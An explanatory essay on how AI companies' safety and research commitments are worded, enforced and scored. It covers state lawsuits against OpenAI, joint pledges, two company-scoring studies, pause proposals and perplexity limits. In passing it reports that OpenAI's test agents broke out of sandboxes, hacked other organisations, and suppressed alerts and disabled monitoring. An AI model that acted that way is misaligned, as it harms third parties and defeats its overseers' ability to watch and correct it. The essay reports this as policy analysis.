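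A company usually faces more legal risk for misdescribing its present practices than for breaking a promise, because a promise is generally fraudulent only if the company never meant to keep it, which is hard to prove. A fraud case over OpenAI's 2023 pledge of compute would be difficult for this reason.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. The state's attorney general alleges that OpenAI put speed and profit ahead of safety, and falsely assured users that a product that encourages self-harm and violence was safe. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is suing under its deceptive trade practices law, among others, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The case concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users, but a false claim about safety research could raise similar issues if it helped sell the product.

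The Federal Trade Commission enforces a national ban on deceptive practices. On 30 September 2026, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

Anthropic took on a different legal risk by publishing a prospectus. In the United States, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important false statement in the offering documents, and they don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. But courts often dismiss complaints about vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery. Investors would struggle to build a case on a sentence like OpenAI's claim to "invest aggressively in alignment research", but they would have a much stronger case over a false figure for alignment spending.

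Securities law protects investors, who can recover only their own financial losses. If a company abandoned its safety research and its share price rose, its shareholders would have little to sue over, even if the public was in more danger.

A company can also make a binding agreement with a prosecutor. OpenAI signed one in 2025 with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, when he cleared its corporate restructuring, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summary of Politico's reporting. The agreement reportedly requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta is much better placed to enforce that requirement than a reader would be to enforce a commitment on OpenAI's blog.

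### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first a state has brought over the cyberattacks by the company's models. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law against public nuisances.

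The caption doesn't cite SB 53, although a breach of another law can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. California may be relying on older laws because the Hugging Face attack killed nobody and probably did far less than $1 billion of damage. Under those laws, California can argue that OpenAI misled people about its testing without showing that the attack came close to a catastrophe.

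In its introduction, California focuses on general assurances and doesn't quote a particular pledge. It alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to keep models from breaking out and causing damage. California calls these assurances misleading. It says OpenAI deliberately removed protections from experimental models, didn't follow its own internal policies, and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

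The allegation about monitoring looks stronger than the one about sandboxes. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running in the tests that led to the attack. If it had told the public that it monitored such tests, that statement was false. A company can honestly but wrongly believe that its sandbox is secure, so the state's case on sandboxes may depend on who at OpenAI knew about the earlier escapes and what the company told the public afterwards.

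California also accuses OpenAI of hiding the scale of the problem. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and many may have been minor. But in September OpenAI published a policy on disclosing such incidents, and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If the policy covered the undisclosed incidents, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that they were too unimportant to disclose.

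OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that California seemed to be singling out one company for a problem that all the major AI developers have found (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a longer statement in which OpenAI says that since July it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

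These steps may persuade a judge that OpenAI needs less supervision in future. But they don't answer the claim that its earlier assurances were misleading, and neither does the fact that other companies have also lost control of their models. The state also disputes OpenAI's cooperation, saying the company responded to subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

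California's nuisance claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI promised. The state argues that unsafe testing threatens everyone who uses an internet-connected computer, and that the possible harm outweighs the social value of testing this way.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state is asking for $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2). If it instead counted each misled customer as a violation, the total for a million customers would be $5 billion.

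California is also seeking any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations and a court order requiring the company to develop and test its models safely. The order could matter more than the money because OpenAI can revise its own frameworks, but would need the court's permission to change an order that required it to monitor every cyber test.

The state has so far made only allegations, and no court had ruled on them in the days after the filing.

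Four days before California sued, advocacy groups including Public Citizen filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. OpenAI therefore can't say that this case singles it out. The groups want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs can't collect the civil penalties that Bonta is seeking. They also have to show that the unfair practices cost them money or property, which may be difficult for groups mainly concerned about a disaster that hasn't happened.

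### Does liability make companies write less precisely?

A company that could be fined for breaking a commitment has a reason to word it so that it is hard to break. In the simple model of a developer that fakes a pledge, a fine increases the loss from getting caught, but vaguer wording makes getting caught less likely. Removing a date or a number may therefore protect the company better than trying to meet the target. If this happens often, the public could end up with enforceable commitments that require little of the companies that made them.

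OpenAI's promises about outside checks fit this pattern. It weakened the promise in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, has the loosest wording: "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts". But the April 2025 change came before SB 53 became law that September, so the law can't explain all of the weakening.

Elsewhere, legal duties seem to have made OpenAI more precise. It says it will publish important changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, with its reasons, in a changelog within 30 days. This commitment scores five on the specificity count, for who, what, by when, on what condition and where. OpenAI also says it will assess the framework at least once every 12 months and decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It never gave a date for revising the Preparedness Framework,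 which no law required it to update.

These precise promises are about paperwork, which is easier to schedule than research. Still, they support the reply that a required framework sets a minimum standard, since a company may have to address a subject it would rather not discuss. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its document for regulators covers "harmful manipulation", including election interference, because the EU's Code requires it. The document also counts an incident as severe at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's.

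Some of the requirements are easy to meet. OpenAI set three levels of danger for hacking but none for manipulation, and called its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It therefore met the requirement to address manipulation without saying what a model would have to do before OpenAI held it back. It's hard to tell how much of the wording is due to liability, because there are only two documents, both from one company and written for different purposes.

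Developers may learn from California's suit to be careful, especially about broad claims. "We use robust monitoring" is false if the company leaves monitors off in an important test. "We monitor all training runs with internet access, but not our cyber evaluations" is safer if it's true, and much more useful to the public. So a ban on misleading statements can encourage developers to be precise about what they do now, even if the threat of fines discourages precise promises about the future.

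The suit could also discourage companies from publishing their safety research. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Another developer might conclude that it shouldn't publish such findings, or shouldn't look for them. Withholding information is also risky, since California is suing over incidents that OpenAI didn't disclose, but a company that never runs the experiments has no results to hand over.

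Lawmakers could reduce this danger by treating honest research more leniently than false assurances. SB 53's defence for reasonable statements made in good faith already does part of this. A legislature could also specify that missing a research goal doesn't break the law if the developer publishes the result and the reasons for it on time. Developers could then put ambitious goals in the frameworks they have to follow, and prosecutors could still act against a developer that hid a failure or never started the work.

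## Joint pledges and how companies compare

A joint pledge is an attempt to give every developer the same duties without a law. It carries no penalty of its own, but outsiders can compare the companies that signed it.

### Writing a text that everyone will sign

The host of a joint pledge usually wants many signatures, and any company can refuse. Suppose a government asks five companies to promise a minimum share of their research staff for safety, and the highest minimums they would accept are 20%, 12%, 10%, 5% and 2%. A minimum of 10% would get three signatures. To get all five, the government has to settle for 2%, or drop the number and ask them only to promise to "advance" safety research. The company willing to give 20% has no reason to object, because it can still do more than it promised.

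The signatories may also be in different businesses. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2023 White House commitments were essentially the same for all 16 companies that eventually signed. Some companies that mostly don't develop models therefore promised to protect model weights. Vague wording makes it easy to write one text that fits both a chatbot company and a maker of design software.

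A joint pledge doesn't always get weaker when more companies sign it. In July 2023 the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company well behind its rivals could have signed without having any model that the commitments covered. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best model.

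A host can also give companies different duties. In 2024 the White House obtained commitments against image-based sexual abuse, and Meta's duties differed from Microsoft's because the two run different kinds of platforms. Separate duties take longer to negotiate, but nobody has to find wording that suits both companies.

### Research in three joint pledges

The seventh of the eight White House commitments covers research on the risks AI poses to society. In it, the companies promise in general terms to protect children and users' privacy, give their trust and safety teams more power, and work on "advancing AI safety research". The research promise scores one on the specificity count because it specifies only who will act. Either one paper a year or a laboratory of 500 people might satisfy it.

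The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues. Nobody specified which laws would qualify, so this is too vague to count as exit terms. Since recent AI laws mostly don't cover research, the research promise may outlast some of the more precise ones.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, including xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai). According to Wang and colleagues, the eight commitments aim to improve risk management, accountability and transparency. They center on safety frameworks, so the research they call for is mainly what those frameworks need, such as tests for dangerous capabilities.

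The Seoul pledge was easier to check than the White House research promise, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. Two years later, Z.ai still had not published one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which also urged Mistral to publish a full framework.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of checks. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside assessor, and a board committee that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed.

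None of the Accord's four layers is a promise to do research. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), which might lead to some research. Concentrating on controls made sense after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. But a company can't monitor a model's alignment well without research into how to measure it, and the Accord doesn't oblige anyone to pay for that research.

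The promise of outside assessment scores two points, for who and what. It gets no point for where the company will report, because the findings go to the board committee and the public may never see them. NDTV Profit notes that the signatories didn't settle who chooses the assessors or what standards they apply, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common method of testing. A company could therefore keep the promise either by giving METR months of access or by hiring a consultancy for a week.

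Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", though Congress would then have to fill in the details they left out.

### Scoring the White House commitments

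Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question about a short passage of the text, and applied them to all 16 companies, which gave 480 scores. They used only material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%. The whole group discussed the rest.

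OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta and Amazon each had 67%. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13%. The average was about 53%. OpenAI's three-point lead over Anthropic came from a single yes-or-no judgement, as OpenAI satisfied 25 indicators and Anthropic 24.

Companies did worst at showing that they protect model weights. Wang and colleagues give an average score of 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which they list among 11 companies that scored zero but give full marks in their score sheet.

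The research commitment was split into four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Google was the only company to satisfy all four. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Salesforce satisfied three, and Anthropic and Apple satisfied two.

Anthropic scored 50%. It earned the indicator for safety research but lost points because Wang and colleagues found no published evidence that it empowered its trust and safety team or advanced privacy. The score is therefore almost useless for judging which company does the most alignment research.

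The indicator for safety research is more relevant, but 12 of the 16 companies satisfied it. Anthropic did so by describing its research directions, Amazon by sharing tools for safeguards and safety testing, and Scale AI by creating a test of knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction. Adobe didn't satisfy it because Wang and colleagues did not count its fairness research as safety research. A yes-or-no indicator gives the same score to a company that publishes a few papers and one with hundreds of people working on the problem.

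Wang and colleagues acknowledged this. They called the four research indicators exceptionally broad and awarded points for anything that met a minimum standard. They credited companies for helpful steps even when the companies were also doing something that contradicted them. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

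### Disclosure and conduct

A score based on what companies publish can be too high or too low. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't describe how gets a zero, yet it may have good reason not to, since the details could help a thief. Only the sixth commitment required public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven without telling anyone.

A company can also score well while letting its own researchers down. OpenAI met the indicator for advancing safety research based on evidence through the end of 2024, the year it closed its Superalignment team after complaints about compute. Those complaints came out through a departing employee and the press, so they couldn't affect the score. The score wasn't necessarily a mistake, since OpenAI was still publishing safety research, but it didn't measure whether the team had enough compute.

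Companies whose main models don't produce sound or pictures automatically got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way.

Wang and colleagues had reasonable grounds for using only companies' own publications. This treats companies alike regardless of press coverage, and a company that dislikes its score can raise it by publishing more. The method is therefore a good test of whether the public could check the commitments, and the public could not do so for about half the indicators.

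Companies usually describe their own progress more generously. Eight of the 16 had published some discussion of how they were meeting the commitments, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with them. Meta counted its published material on its models' abilities and limits as sharing information about risks, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems.

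Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report on each commitment, for instance six months after signing, and explain what they did differently because of it. The explanation matters more than the report. Google was already publishing safety research before it made its White House pledge, so its perfect score on the research commitment doesn't show that the pledge led to any additional research.

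### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies about twice a year. Its summer 2026 edition covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The evidence came from companies' publications, test results, press reports and a 35-question survey sent to each company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied to the survey. xAI, which had replied to earlier surveys, did not.

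Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, from A+ to F, and could give more weight to the indicators they thought most important. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six results.

Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The large gaps are more informative than the small ones. On the four-point scale behind the letters, Anthropic had 2.66 and xAI 0.65, but Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.88 to 0.87. If four experts graded an area and one of them had graded Alibaba a full letter higher, its score in that area would have risen by a quarter of a point and its average across the six areas by about 0.04, enough to overtake Z.ai.

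For safety frameworks, one of the six areas, the experts looked at how well a company identifies risks, whether it turns them into measurable thresholds, what it does about them, and who is in charge. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The institute found nothing connecting a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release. It couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. It also wanted OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

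Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also lost standing with the experts because they had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain limits. One expert called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a replacement.

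Research on alignment falls under "existential safety", the area with the worst grades. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and everyone else an F. The area also covers a company's strategy for catastrophic risks, its monitoring of models in internal use, and its support for outside researchers, so a company could publish the best alignment research and still do badly because it had no credible plan for superintelligence. Some of the experts doubted the value of popular research methods such as interpretability, on the grounds that "detection is not prevention".

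A few of the indicators reflect the institute's own opinions about what companies should do. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another is whether it answered the institute's survey. A company that honestly disagrees with the ban loses credit, though these are only two of the 37 indicators.

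The index also shares a weakness with the White House study. The institute can't verify most of what companies tell it and acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The index's evidence stops a few weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the grades don't account for the break-in or the outside evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have since given access.

### Where the rankings disagree

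This table puts the two assessments side by side.

| | White House commitments, overall | White House research commitment | Safety Index, overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 75% | C | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 50% | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google (DeepMind in the index) | 77% | 100% | C | C | D |
| Microsoft | 73% | 75% | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
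| Meta | 67% | 75% | D+ | C- | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | Did not sign | F | D | F |

The two overall rankings put the four companies they share in the same order, except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places. One indicator separated those two in the White House study.

The results for research are much further apart. Meta satisfied three-quarters of the White House research commitment but failed the institute's assessment of existential safety. Both results can be right because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether Meta had done anything that counted as safety research, privacy work or child protection, and found that it had. The institute's experts judged Meta badly prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

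The studies also use different standards. The White House study gave companies full credit for meeting a low bar, so someone who read only that study might think OpenAI had done nearly everything it should. The institute's experts graded companies against what they thought the danger required. No company came close, which might leave a reader of that study alone thinking that none had started.

Microsoft is missing from the index because the institute chose companies mainly by their models' position on a public leaderboard and their continued investment in frontier systems. Anyone comparing the largest companies therefore has no detailed score for Microsoft more recent than 2024.

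Neither assessment is a good guide to research commitments alone, because neither checks whether a company kept its specific promises about research, such as a project's date or the size of a budget. The low grades for existential safety are probably the more useful warning, because the graders looked at the substance of the companies' plans.

### Proposals that depend on rivals

Several companies have offered to slow down if others do. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other in mid-2026 that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. Every offer required well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would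 start or end a pause.

The argument Anthropic made when it dropped its promise to pause alone also supports such conditions. If every company accepts the same limit, each gives up less and the public gains more.

But a conditional offer is also easy to fake. Suppose a developer would lose 20 by limiting its models and gain 2 in good publicity by proposing a joint limit. If it thinks its rivals have only a 5% chance of agreeing, its expected loss is 1 (5% of 20), so the proposal is worth making even if the developer hopes it will fail. The offer becomes better evidence of sincerity as agreement becomes more likely.

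Two proposals of this kind appeared within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. Amodei asked for a law in the second part of his essay on pacing the frontier. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that he wants public agencies or licensed outsiders to test models and be able to block their training or release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, which would give people time to find a hidden fault before it could affect the next model.

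Altman and Brockman proposed an agreement among developers on how far AI would be allowed to surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

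Amodei's plan needs legislation, which is a serious obstacle while Trump favours light regulation, but a careless rival couldn't opt out of it. Altman and Brockman's plan could start sooner, but it needs the agreement of the companies it is meant to restrain. Diario TI notes that they don't specify where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman seems aware of this. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said "the details will matter a lot".

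OpenAI made one promise that doesn't depend on rivals. Altman and Brockman wrote that if superintelligence could be built only by letting people lose control of their future, OpenAI would choose not to build it at all. They think other frontier developers should be prepared to promise the same. The promise scores one on the specificity count, for naming who is making it. If OpenAI built a superintelligent system next year, it could say that people were still in control, and the promise includes no test that a critic could use to prove otherwise.

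Both companies have also slowed training on their own. OpenAI pointed to its September halt in training its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to the Greek site Infocom, citing TechCrunch. If so, the delay is better evidence of restraint than the pauses that followed break-ins earlier in the year. But Anthropic was also asking for a law on pacing at the time, and the delay made that request look more serious.

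### Checking perplexity

Any agreed limit on capability needs a measure that works for every company. OpenAI favours using perplexity alongside other tests, and has published how its own models' perplexity has changed over time, even though rivals could learn something from the figures.

To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model a text and record the probability it assigned to each word before seeing it. If the text has *N* words and the probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

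perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*N*)

Suppose a model gives the four words of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the model's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, so lower is better.

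Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for shared measures of progress on 22 November. He has also acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, Infocom reports. One likely reason is that models read pieces of text called tokens rather than whole words, and companies divide text differently. If a second model also gave the whole text a probability of 1/64 but split it into six tokens, its perplexity would be the sixth root of 64, which is 2. It would score the same as the better model above but predict the text no better than the first one.

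Companies could fix this by measuring per character instead of per token and using the same text. They would have to keep the text secret, because a model that has seen it in training will predict it unusually well.

Pachocki also acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from letting a model reason step by step before it answers, which is a harder problem to fix. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still build a much more capable system by letting the same model reason for longer. This is presumably part of why OpenAI wants other tests too.

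Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code. For now this may not matter much, since OpenAI has little to gain by making its models look worse than they are. If there were a binding limit, every developer near it would have a reason to report a high perplexity, for example by choosing a difficult text. An outside evaluator would then have to run the test on each company's models, and would need to know that the company hadn't hidden a better one.

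### Six companies side by side

The last table lists each company's most specific current commitment to safety research, which here includes testing and evaluation. It leaves out plans and goals that a company says aren't binding, such as Anthropic's roadmap goals for January 2027 and OpenAI's intended follow-up with the evaluators at Transluce.

OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge also scores three and arguably runs until July 2027, but its terms are disputed, so the table uses a clearer promise. For Meta and xAI, the table lists the Accord's promise of outside assessment, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also made. Microsoft didn't sign the Accord, so the table lists the older, vaguer White House promise for it.

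A higher count doesn't mean a company is safer. xAI's count is higher than Microsoft's because Musk signed a slightly more precise text in September, but in June the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

| Company | Most specific current research commitment | Specificity count | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Give $7.5 million to the Alignment Project | 3 (who, what, how much) | Part of the fund's announced total of more than £27 million |
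| Anthropic | Publish a Risk Report, with evidence, every three to six months | 4 (who, what, by when, where) | Published a report in August 2026; METR found that it understated how much research was speeding up |
| Google DeepMind | Find dangerous abilities early and protect them | 2 (who, what) | Has added manipulation, misalignment and internal use to its safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute |
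| Meta | Have an independent outsider assess its safety controls | 2 (who, what) | None known |
| Microsoft | Advance AI safety research | 1 (who) | Met a minimum standard by the end of 2024, according to Wang and colleagues |
| xAI | Have an independent outsider assess its safety controls | 2 (who, what) | None known |
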